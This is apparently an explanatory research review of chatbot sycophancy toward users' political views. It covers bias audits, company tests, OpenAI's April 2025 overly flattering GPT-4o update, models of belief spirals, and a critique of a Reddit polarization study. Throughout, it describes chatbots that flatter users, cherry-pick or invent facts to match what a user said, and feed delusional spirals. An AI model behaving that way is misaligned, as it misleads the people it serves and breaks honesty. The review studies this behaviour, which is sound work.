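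Timoneda queried the commercial models through their APIs and ran the other models locally. The results therefore don't reflect any instructions that companies add in their own apps, which could make the replies more or less agreeable.

### Whether one side gets more agreement

A chatbot could also adapt more to one camp than to the other, which a single value of b can't describe. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions with and without a line about who was asking. Without that line, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 divisive questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. By the researchers'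 main measure, the answers shifted eight times as far toward conservatives as toward progressives.

Part of the reason is probably that the models started on the left and had little room to move further. But when Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, without any information about that person, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The models may therefore already treat an anonymous question as coming from the left, and what auditors measure as a chatbot's own lean may include some sycophancy toward an imagined user.

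Other audits, by contrast, found models more receptive to left-leaning users. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found this across several model families, both in debates reconstructed from a website and in controlled conversations. In Timoneda's audit, most systems also adapted more readily to liberals while the users were still explaining their views. The findings may differ because Törnberg and Schimmel used labels to convey users' politics, while Timoneda's users stated opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some respond more to a stated opinion and others to a label such as a party name. It isn't yet clear which side gets more agreement overall.

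Chatbots can also adapt to a user's politics when answering questions on other subjects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it a user's political statements, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it had inferred. In Timoneda's audit, only Grok let a user's view on abortion affect its answer to a question about guns.

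### The companies' own tests

AI companies have also published tests of their chatbots for political bias, partly in response to pressure from the US government. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI systems out of the government. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI presented a test that October and Anthropic followed in November, as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against such systems.

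OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias by grading its answers to about 500 prompts written with different political slants. The company reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). When bias did appear, MediaPost reports, the model often presented a political opinion as its own, covered only one side, or used emotional language that amplified the user's slant. The last of these is the closest to sycophancy. The test leaves out answers based on web searches, according to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, so it doesn't assess which sources ChatGPT chooses.

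Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same kind of request from two opposing political viewpoints, and scored whether a model engaged equally well with both. AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Because a Claude model did the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The company conceded that researchers have no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

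These tests do little to rule out sycophancy. Timoneda points out that they vary the prompt instead of the user and end after one reply. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against rent control, then tell a landlord and a tenant organiser that each is right, and still get a perfect score for even-handedness. OpenAI's slanted prompts come closer to testing for sycophancy, because a loaded question hints at the asker's views. But a single question cannot show whether a chatbot drifts toward its user's views over ten messages.

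### One update, 500 million users

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 shows how quickly a company can change a chatbot. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post from May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

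OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its explanation fits the account of how training on ratings can produce sycophancy. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

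Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company has since said it would add such a test and would treat behavioural problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update probably raised b in the formula for all of them at once, something no newspaper or party could do to its audience. But the episode lasted only about four days. If roughly 27 in 10,000 messages contain a political opinion, and people each wrote about as many messages as they did that July, ChatGPT would have received some 20 million such messages in that time. If the effects on opinion faded as quickly as in most studies of political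 persuasion, little would have remained by the summer. An update that was only slightly too agreeable would be more worrying, because users might not complain and the company might never withdraw it.

Gradual changes are also hard for outsiders to spot. Timoneda compared saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 to conversations with Grok 4.3 from July. Grok 3 rarely took a position on abortion, but when it did, its answers leaned toward the user's side, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still leaned toward conservatives' views but no longer toward liberals', and its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as centrist, the overall average fell only slightly, from 5.10 to 4.72. Nobody can repeat the comparison with new conversations, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

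## Mathematical models of users, chatbots and social networks

Audits have found that chatbots often give people with opposing politics different replies, and that many of these replies are milder than the reader's own view. Nobody has followed a population for long enough to see the long-term effect, so researchers use mathematical models. In some models, agreeable chatbots split a society into camps that confidently hold opposite views, while in others chatbots bring everyone's opinions closer together. Much of the difference comes from modelers' different assumptions about how users respond to a reply that agrees with them.

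### Agreement as evidence or as a position

A woman who thinks it 60% likely that a bypass would relieve her town's traffic might take a chatbot's agreement as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Her 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If she supposes that the chatbot agrees with her 60% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is also 1.5. After three agreements, her odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

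If she knows that the chatbot always agrees, its agreement is equally likely whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 60%. Most users probably fall somewhere in between. If she thinks the chatbot agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, three agreements would take her from 60% to 68%. A single disagreement would instead take her from 60% down to 43%, because disagreement is so unusual. Under this evidence rule, agreement misleads people only to the extent that they underestimate how readily the chatbot agrees.

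A user might instead treat the reply as another person's opinion and move part of the way toward it. Suppose two users start at +3 and −3 on a political scale from −5 to +5, and a chatbot's replies are always on the same side as the user but only 60% as far from the centre. If each user moves a fifth of the way toward each reply, their distance from the centre shrinks by 8% with every reply, and after ten replies they stand at about +1.3 and −1.3. Under this averaging rule, a chatbot that leans toward its users still brings them together, as long as its replies are milder than their views.

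In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this kind of movement assimilation. They distinguish it from directional updating, in which people move in the positive or negative direction, depending on which side of the centre another opinion is on. Under directional updating, a reply at +1.8 would push a user at +3 further out, because both are on the same side of the centre. So the same mild reply can narrow or widen a divide, according to which rule people follow.

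### Which rule fits the experiments

Models that average people's opinions track their positions but not their certainty, which is what chatbots change most reliably. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who had talked to the more sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that their side was right than people who had no chat, but made much the same choices, so an averaging model would show no effect.

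Averaging also fits the data on political opinions poorly. If the answers in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues had a spread of about 3 points on their scale from 0 to 10, one reply of the kind described above would have reduced it by about 0.24 points, and each later reply would have reduced it further. Instead, the spread rose by about 0.1 points. Rathje and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot left opinions more extreme than a chat about pets did. Averaging can explain this only if the chatbot's replies were more extreme than the users' opinions. That is possible, since the chatbot was instructed to agree and may have agreed too strongly, but nobody seems to have measured how extreme its replies were.

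The evidence rule, at least in its simplest form, also fits the results poorly. About 62% of the points raised by Conlon and Schwardmann's default-style chatbot, or roughly five in eight, favored the user's leaning. If each point shifted the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, a user at 60% who read five points in favor and three against would rise to 77%. The participants instead moved toward the middle.

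One can keep the rule by adopting Conlon and Schwardmann's own explanation, that people learn mostly from points they had overlooked. If the user already knew three of the five supporting points and none of the opposing ones, they hear two new points in favor and three against, and the belief falls to 50%. But the prediction then depends on what each user knew beforehand, and it could reverse for people who have already heard the other side's arguments.

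### Certainty without progress

Batista and Griffiths use the evidence rule to explain how a chatbot can make people surer without bringing them closer to the truth. In their model, a user assigns probabilities to several possible explanations, picks one as a guess in proportion to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and returns examples from the real world. A sycophantic one returns examples that would be typical if the guess were right, and the user mistakes them for random real-world examples.

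Suppose the woman asks for reports on bypasses in other towns. Each report has a 60% chance of being favorable if bypasses work and a 40% chance if they don't. She thinks it 60% likely that they work, so she has a 60% chance of telling the chatbot that they do and a 40% chance of telling it that they don't. In both cases, it picks reports as if she were right.

1. The chance that her next report is favorable is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.
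2. A favorable report raises her belief to 69%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 50%.
3. Her average belief after the report is 0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50%, which is 60% again.

The same holds for every later report. Across a thousand such users, the average belief stays at 60% forever, whether or not bypasses work.

But individual users don't stay at 60%. Someone who happens to get two favorable reports becomes surer that bypasses work, tells the chatbot so more often, and therefore gets more favorable reports. Eventually, about 600 of the thousand users become almost certain that bypasses work and 400 become almost certain that they don't. With an unbiased chatbot, all thousand would settle on the truth. If bypasses do work, about 60 of the first 100 reports are favorable and 40 are not, and the 20 extra favorable reports bring a typical user's odds that they work to about 5,000 to 1.

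The town has thus gone from mild agreement to two confident camps, though its average opinion has not changed. This split depends on users choosing partly at random what to tell the chatbot. If they all kept voicing the view they found more likely at first, they would all hear mostly favorable reports, and the whole town would become certain that bypasses work. In this model, sycophancy magnifies the differences users bring to the chatbot, and if they bring none, it can lead them all to the same error.

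In Batista and Griffiths's number game, players grew more confident when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guess, which supports one part of the model. The model's chatbot is less realistic, because ordinary chatbots also give some evidence that doesn't fit the user's guess.

### Spirals in a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, covers this mixed case. A simulated user talks with a chatbot about a yes-or-no matter, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

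1. The user voices one of the two opinions, picking each in proportion to how likely she thinks it is.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. With a probability the researchers call π, the chatbot picks whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if it needs to. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
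4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, taking the reply for an honest random pick.

The user starts out 50% sure of the false answer, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes twelve more facts for the false answer than against it. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

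With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users spiraled. The other half became just as sure of the true answer, but by luck, because the chatbot's reports did not depend on the facts. As in Batista and Griffiths's model, users who began with identical beliefs ended up at opposite extremes.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. Falsehoods are therefore only part of the problem. With the sycophantic chatbot, the user's opinion also shapes the next reply, which in turn shapes her next opinion.

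The user in this model is "ideal" because she reasons perfectly from her beliefs about the chatbot. Her only mistake is believing it is impartial. The simulations show that careful thinking doesn't protect people from a source whose bias they haven't noticed. They don't show that careful thinkers are as vulnerable as careless ones.

### True facts and warnings

When Chandra and colleagues limited the chatbot to true facts, spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with π. When a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of reporting a fact that supports it. A sycophantic chatbot can report such a fact whenever at least one of its two facts supports the opinion, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

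A user who is already convinced of the false answer keeps getting more support than contradiction if π is above about 0.42. That threshold falls to about 0.19 if the chatbot can choose from five facts, because it can then find a supporting one 92% of the time. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than five facts to choose from, but real facts on a topic also repeat one another, and a sensible user wouldn't count ten articles on the same study as ten pieces of evidence.

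Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is around 50% to 70% for leading models, based on SycEval. This is only a rough guide, because SycEval tests whether models give in to rebuttals, not how they choose among facts.

The other remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how the sycophantic chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and works out both π and the truth from the replies. If the chatbot keeps supporting whatever she has just said, she infers that π is high and discounts its replies, so her belief stays near 50%.

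Warning the simulated user worked well against very sycophantic chatbots, and it made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy (π). Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. A moderately sycophantic chatbot reports enough honest facts to keep the user's trust, and she can't tell which replies are honest. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that cherry-picked true facts than with one that made facts up, probably because cherry-picking is harder to detect. Sun and Wang found something similar in people, who trusted a chatbot more when it moved toward their opinion in a neutral tone than when it also complimented them.

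Real users often don't discount a chatbot's agreement at all. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased, the same mistake that the unwarned user makes in the model. Even users who suspect sycophancy may not be protected. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was living in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy and kept spiraling.

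Some users notice sycophancy and like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts about ChatGPT, found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior in about 10% of discussions and reports of damaged trust in about 1.3%. ChatGPT's flattery had left one person "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, but it seems unsafe to assume that people who recognize it will correct for it.

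### Chatbots that adjust to the user

In the models so far, the chatbot's tendency to agree is fixed. *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* (Gallacher, 2026) lets it respond to the user's satisfaction. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), this two-way coupling makes users spiral faster and can produce sycophancy that the designers did not build in.

Shapira and colleagues' formula for training implies that if a first round raised a chatbot's rate of endorsing a false claim from 30% to 54%, a second round on the same kind of ratings would raise it to 76%, and a third to 90%.

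The weak point is the assumption that more agreement always means more satisfaction. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default-style one. If satisfaction levels off near the amount of agreement chatbots already show, the feedback loop between agreement and satisfaction stops there. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that users' ratings can start the loop and their complaints can stop it.

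The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model responds only to what the user has just said, but real chatbots also build on their own earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* estimated the strength of both influences from the chat logs of 19 people with delusions. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was much weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's effect after about two turns.

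The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. If this holds more widely, a user who began to have doubts might not be able to turn the conversation around by voicing them. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, the chatbot changes what it supports as soon as the user changes their opinion. But the findings about delusional messages are based on the order of messages among people who had already come to harm, so they can't prove what caused what.

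### A threshold for self-sustaining beliefs

In an earlier paper, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), the same team as *Teacher Knows It Best* asked how strong the feedback must be before a belief sustains itself. Their variable H is the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a false belief, so H is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the simplest case, H changes at the rate

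aH − r(e^H − e^−H).

The first term is the chatbot's pull, which grows with the user's conviction. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term is the user's tendency to return to an undecided state, with strength r.

If a is smaller than 2r, the return is stronger than the echo and the user drifts back to 50%. If a is larger than 2r, 50% is unstable, so a small move away from it grows. With r at 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At a = 1.5, a user who starts at 51% ends up at 84%, and one who starts at 49% ends up at 16%. At a = 2, the same two users end up at 90% and 10%.

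If real users were near the threshold, a slightly more agreeable chatbot could turn a trivial difference into a deep one. However, nobody has measured a or r, and the experiments show little sign of a jump. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks, the gap between camps narrowed by less where the chatbot's arguments were more one-sided, but the change was gradual. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, certainty in the agreeable group stayed flat or fell. Both results are what one would expect below the threshold, but they could also mean that the threshold doesn't exist.

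The return to 50% is also a strange assumption for politics. Without a chatbot, someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years doesn't gradually become undecided. The full model allows for a resting point other than 50%, but one still has to guess how strongly it pulls opinions back.

### Adding another person

People also talk to one another, which could undo a chatbot's effect on their opinions. Researchers usually start modeling this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model from 1990. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of such models, describes each person as having a fixed private opinion and a changing public one, which is a weighted average of their private opinion and the opinions people around them currently express.

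Imagine two neighbors who disagree about the bypass, one at +1 and the other at −1. Each puts weight w on their starting view and the rest, 1 − w, on what the other says. They keep talking until neither opinion changes. By symmetry, if the first neighbor ends up at x, the second ends up at −x, so

x = w − (1 − w)x.

This gives x = w/(2 − w), so the two end up 2w/(2 − w) apart. With w at 0.5, the final gap is 0.67 points, down from 2 at the start. If validation from a chatbot makes both of them hold on to their starting views a little harder, raising w to 0.6, the final gap is 0.86.

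The two neighbors have moved toward each other less than they would have without the chatbot, though neither has become more extreme. Entrenchment of this kind could keep a society divided even if chatbots never make anyone more extreme. A study that compares people's opinions only with what they thought before would not detect it.

If only the first neighbor uses the chatbot, with a w of 0.6 against the other's 0.5, their opinions settle at +0.5 and −0.25. The gap between them is 0.75, and the midpoint has shifted toward the chatbot user. In this model, the more stubborn person pulls the other toward their own view, so a chatbot that entrenched one party's voters more than the other's could move the average opinion of a whole population.

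The model can also include a chatbot as a separate source of influence. If each neighbor gives it a weight of 0.2, and it replies with a position 60% as far from the centre as the neighbor's current one, the effect depends on whose influence it replaces.

| Weight on own starting view | Weight on the neighbor | Weight on the chatbot | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.86 |
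| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

In the third row, the chatbot takes attention away from the neighbor. The gap widens almost as much as when the two became more stubborn, even though every reply is milder than the reader's own view. Even a chatbot that always replied with a position of 0 would leave a gap of 0.77, because a neutral view has replaced an opposing one. In the last row, the chatbot instead takes weight from the neighbors' starting views, and the gap narrows.

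Experiments give only hints about which row is realistic. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used an agreeable chatbot found other people slightly less rewarding to talk to, which somewhat favors the third row. Their intellectual humility did not differ from the neutral group's, so the trial provides no evidence for a higher w. The model also has the problems that come with averaging.

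### An assistant that remembers who you were

The anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model is fixed. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind replace it with a personal assistant that keeps updating its estimate of its user's values. They mainly study whether people could become stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances.

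At each step, the assistant's picture moves part of the way toward the user's current values, at a learning rate λ. The assistant in turn pulls the user toward its picture, with strength α. The user also learns from the world, moving a fraction of the way toward whatever values would serve best at the time. If the world changes steadily, the user trails behind it by

(1 + α/λ) / (learning from the world)

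steps. With the paper's default settings, a user without an assistant learns at a rate of 0.05 and trails by 20 steps. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1 doubles this to 40. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would be only 24 steps.

In this model, an assistant that mirrors the user's current views does little harm, but one that mirrors their views from last year holds them back. Tomašev and colleagues add an index for sycophancy, which hides from users how out of date the assistant's picture of them has become. In their formula, users rely on the assistant less as the mismatch between that picture and their current views grows. With a mismatch of 0.5 and the default settings, they use it 29% of the time, but this rises to 78% if sycophancy hides four fifths of the mismatch's effect.

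This model describes a different kind of hardening, in which a population responds slowly to new circumstances without necessarily splitting into camps. It does not fit political opinion well, because it assumes that some set of values is best for the times, and people disagree about which set that is. Its assumption that an assistant pulls users back toward their own past views is also untested.

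### Networks that can tip

*Teacher Knows It Best* extends the single-user model of self-sustaining belief to a social network. Each person follows the single-user equation, in which a chatbot amplifies whatever the person leans toward, with an added pull toward the views of the people they know. Ghosh and colleagues then place a few "teachers" among the best-connected people. The teachers start out as mistaken as everyone else, but they move toward the truth at a steady speed, and other people's views cannot pull them back.

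Well-connected people matter because they take part in many relationships. In a typical network with a few large hubs, the best-connected 1% of people can have 10% of all the connections, compared with about 1% in a network where everyone has a similar number of friends.

At first, the society keeps its false belief while the teachers move away from it, because each person's chatbot and friends keep confirming it. The teachers' influence grows as they move, until the false belief is no longer stable and the average opinion shifts to the true side. Ghosh and colleagues derived a formula for this tipping time, which matched simulations on several kinds of network, more closely as the network grew. In their model, for a fixed budget, a few fast-learning teachers at the largest hubs worked better than many slow ones, as long as the teachers began deep enough in the false belief.

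The tipping point depends heavily on how strongly people conform to those around them. Take a society whose chatbots are twice as strong as the threshold for self-sustaining beliefs, with six connections per person and teachers who hold 10% of all connections. If the pull along each connection is 0.1, the value in the paper's first simulations, the formula puts the tipping point at teacher odds of about 900,000 to 1 in favor of the truth. If the pull is 1, the society tips when the teachers are about 60% sure of the truth. No study has measured the strength of this pull in conversations about politics.

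The large odds reflect a deeper problem with the model, in which people pull harder on each other the further apart their views are, without limit. In real arguments, people may stop listening to someone who is far more certain than they are. Tomašev and colleagues mention an older family of models, called bounded confidence, in which people listen only to those whose views are fairly close to their own. In these models, populations break up into separate groups, and a teacher who moved too quickly would lose all influence.

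Some of the paper's simulations may not show tipping. Under the paper's own condition, a society needs a resilience value of at least 1 to have a tipping point, and the default settings for the first simulations give at most 0.88. The average opinion in those runs would move gradually toward the truth under the teachers' influence.

The network also has one average opinion and no opposing camps. The formula works least well where people's friends are mostly friends with one another, as in the clustered networks that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Political friendships tend to cluster this way, so the theory is weakest where it matters most for polarization. It is best read as an argument that well-informed, well-connected people could counteract chatbots, but it does not estimate how many would be needed.

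### Opinions that return through training

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people then learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could lead a whole population to settle on the same false beliefs. In their model, one chatbot and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes their own observations and also listens to the chatbot, which has learned from all the users. The users treat what it tells them as independent information, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions.

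Whether opinions harden depends on how much confidence remains after it passes from users to the chatbot and back. Suppose 100 users each give the chatbot's confidence a weight of 0.11, and the chatbot gives each user's confidence the same weight. One round trip multiplies confidence by 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21, so everyone becomes 21% more confident each time without learning anything new. Errors in the earliest observations grow along with the confidence, and new observations arrive too slowly to correct them. With weights of 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the repeated confidence fades and the users find the truth.

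The general condition is that the number of users, multiplied by the two weights, must exceed 1. Having a billion users does not guarantee this, because the weights may shrink as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a large group less than they trust a single friend. The condition is much harder to meet for a chatbot that learns from only one user, because the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself.

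Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with 100 language-model agents that discussed four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" summarized the agents' opinions and reported the summary to them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the agents had instructions to consult the authority, and language models playing people may be swayed more easily than people are.

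This effect is the opposite of the one Chandra and colleagues describe. A chatbot that agrees with each user separately can split a population, while a chatbot that learns from everyone and tells everyone the same thing can make a population uniform and wrong. The two effects could counteract each other. A company that reduced sycophancy by giving all users the same answer would remove the risk of a split but might increase the risk of a shared error.

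To look for the feedback loop between chatbots and their users in real use, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year of data, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downward when the site switched to newer versions of the models, which the hypothesis predicts, since each version had learned from more recent human writing.

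Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who the user was, the date and other differences. The results on all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. Their measures also record which ideas people bring up, not what they think of them. A thousand users who asked about abortion would look uniform even if half were for it and half against.

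## Studies of public opinion and online debate since chatbots spread

Few studies have examined whether chatbots have changed opinion in a real society, a question mathematical models can't answer. The most ambitious one covers Reddit, an American discussion site, in the months around ChatGPT's release. It found that liberals and conservatives moved apart while their comments grew calmer. The calmer tone is probably real, but the widening gap looks like an artifact of how the researchers sorted people into camps.

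### Seven million posts and comments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people from r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news. They measured how the forum changed from the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This should remove anything that happens every winter and leave the effect of whatever was new in 2022.

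The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" and "affordable care act" count as liberal, and "gas prices" and "voter ID laws" as conservative. They then averaged the scores of everything each person had posted between June 1 and December 1, 2021, and put people with an average below 0 in the liberal camp and those above 0 in the conservative one.

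Compared with the year before, liberals' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after ChatGPT's release and conservatives' became 0.0026 more conservative. Both shifts are less than 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues call them substantial because they would push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% of its camp, but at least half of all comments score exactly 0, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

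Wang and colleagues found that replies a detector judged to be AI-assisted leaned further toward the position of the post they answered than other replies did, which they attribute to sycophancy. This made exchanges more one-sided when a liberal answered a liberal, and brought the two a little closer when a liberal answered a conservative. The effect was larger for replies within a camp. Wang and colleagues note that they measured what people post, not what they believe.

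The slant score is crude. "Money laundering" is on the Republican list, so a comment accusing Donald Trump of it would count as conservative. The conservative camp wrote 3.5 million of the comments and the liberal camp 2.2 million, which is surprising for a forum with a reputation for leaning left. The researchers compared their score with seven machine-learning classifiers of political text and found a positive relationship with each, but even the strongest explained only 0.1% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.03.

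### Where the shift came from

The reported effect is the difference between two years' changes, so it could come from the change in either year. The table below uses the paper's figures to separate the two, giving the change in each camp's comments from September–November to the following three months. The 2020–21 figures come from one of the paper's robustness checks.

| Year | Liberal camp | Conservative camp |
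|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 0.0003 more liberal | 0.0001 less conservative |
| 2021–22 | 0.0029 less liberal | 0.0029 less conservative |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | 0.0001 more liberal | 0.0003 less conservative |

Neither camp moved noticeably when ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the comparison year, when both camps moved toward neutral. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the camps diverged only relative to a baseline. They treat that baseline as seasonal, which implies that the camps would have drawn together again in the winter of 2022–23 without ChatGPT. But the camps did not draw together in 2020–21 either, although a disputed presidential election and the attack on the Capitol made that winter unusual.

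A simpler explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an unusual score to score closer to average the next time. The researchers sorted people by their comments from June to December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year but none of the months around ChatGPT's release. The paper does not discuss this problem, and the objection comes from arithmetic on its tables, not from a published critique.

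In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with no political leaning, each person posts one comment per season. By chance, one comment in ten contains a conservative phrase and scores +0.1, one in ten contains a liberal phrase and scores −0.1, and the rest score 0.

1. Sorting by the comments of autumn 2021 puts 100 people in the conservative camp, with an average of +0.1.
2. Their comments the next winter average 0, because the phrase was a coincidence. The camp has moved 0.1 toward neutral.
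3. Their comments in autumn 2022 and the winter after it also average 0, so the camp does not move at all in the year of ChatGPT's release.
4. Subtracting the first change from the second gives a shift of 0.1 in the conservative direction.

The liberal group shifts by 0.1 in the opposite direction, so ChatGPT seems to have polarized people who have no political views. The real analysis compares each author with their own earlier comments, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same author scored unusually high in autumn 2021 and closer to 0 afterward.

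If this explanation is right, the reported effect should be largest where the sorting is least reliable. Someone who posts 200 comments has a fairly stable average, but someone who posts two can land in a camp because of a single mention of gas prices. The effect should also be large among people with the most extreme averages, which have the most room to move back toward the middle. The paper's figures for liberal-leaning commenters fit both predictions.

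| Liberal-leaning authors | Move toward neutral in 2021–22 | Reported effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most active 10% | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |
| Everyone else | 0.0084 | 0.0082 |
| Most partisan third | 0.0150 | 0.0146 |
| Middle third | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Most centrist third | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |

In every row, the effect attributed to ChatGPT is about as large as the move toward neutral a year earlier. The conservative camp shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues instead argue that the effect was larger among less active authors because they relied on ChatGPT more, since their comments became longer and looked less human relative to the year before. That difference also comes from the comparison year. In the year of ChatGPT's release, less active authors' comments stayed about the same length after November 30 and scored slightly more human.

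### Whether the paper's checks answer this

The researchers ran three checks using false release dates for ChatGPT. They hoped to find no polarization before the real release and interpreted the results that way, but regression to the mean would also produce all three results.

- *One year earlier.* This check compares 2021–22 with 2020–21. The year in which the camps moved toward neutral now takes the place of the release year, so the effect should keep its size and change direction. It does: liberals become 0.0033 less liberal and conservatives 0.0030 less conservative.
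- *Six months earlier.* The comparison date becomes May 30, 2021, two days before the sorting window opens. The camps should therefore seem to spread apart in the comparison year, and liberals' comments did become 0.0033 more liberal. A year later they hardly moved, so the check again finds an effect in the opposite direction.
- *The midterm election of November 8, 2022.* The comparison months of 2021 now fall inside the window on both sides of the date, so there should be little effect. Liberals became 0.0009 more liberal and conservatives 0.0004 less conservative.

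A week-by-week chart in the paper shows the camps separating immediately after ChatGPT's release, with almost no trend beforehand. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the window for sorting the camps closed on December 1, 2021, one day after the comparison year's dividing line, so regression to the mean would begin at almost the same time.

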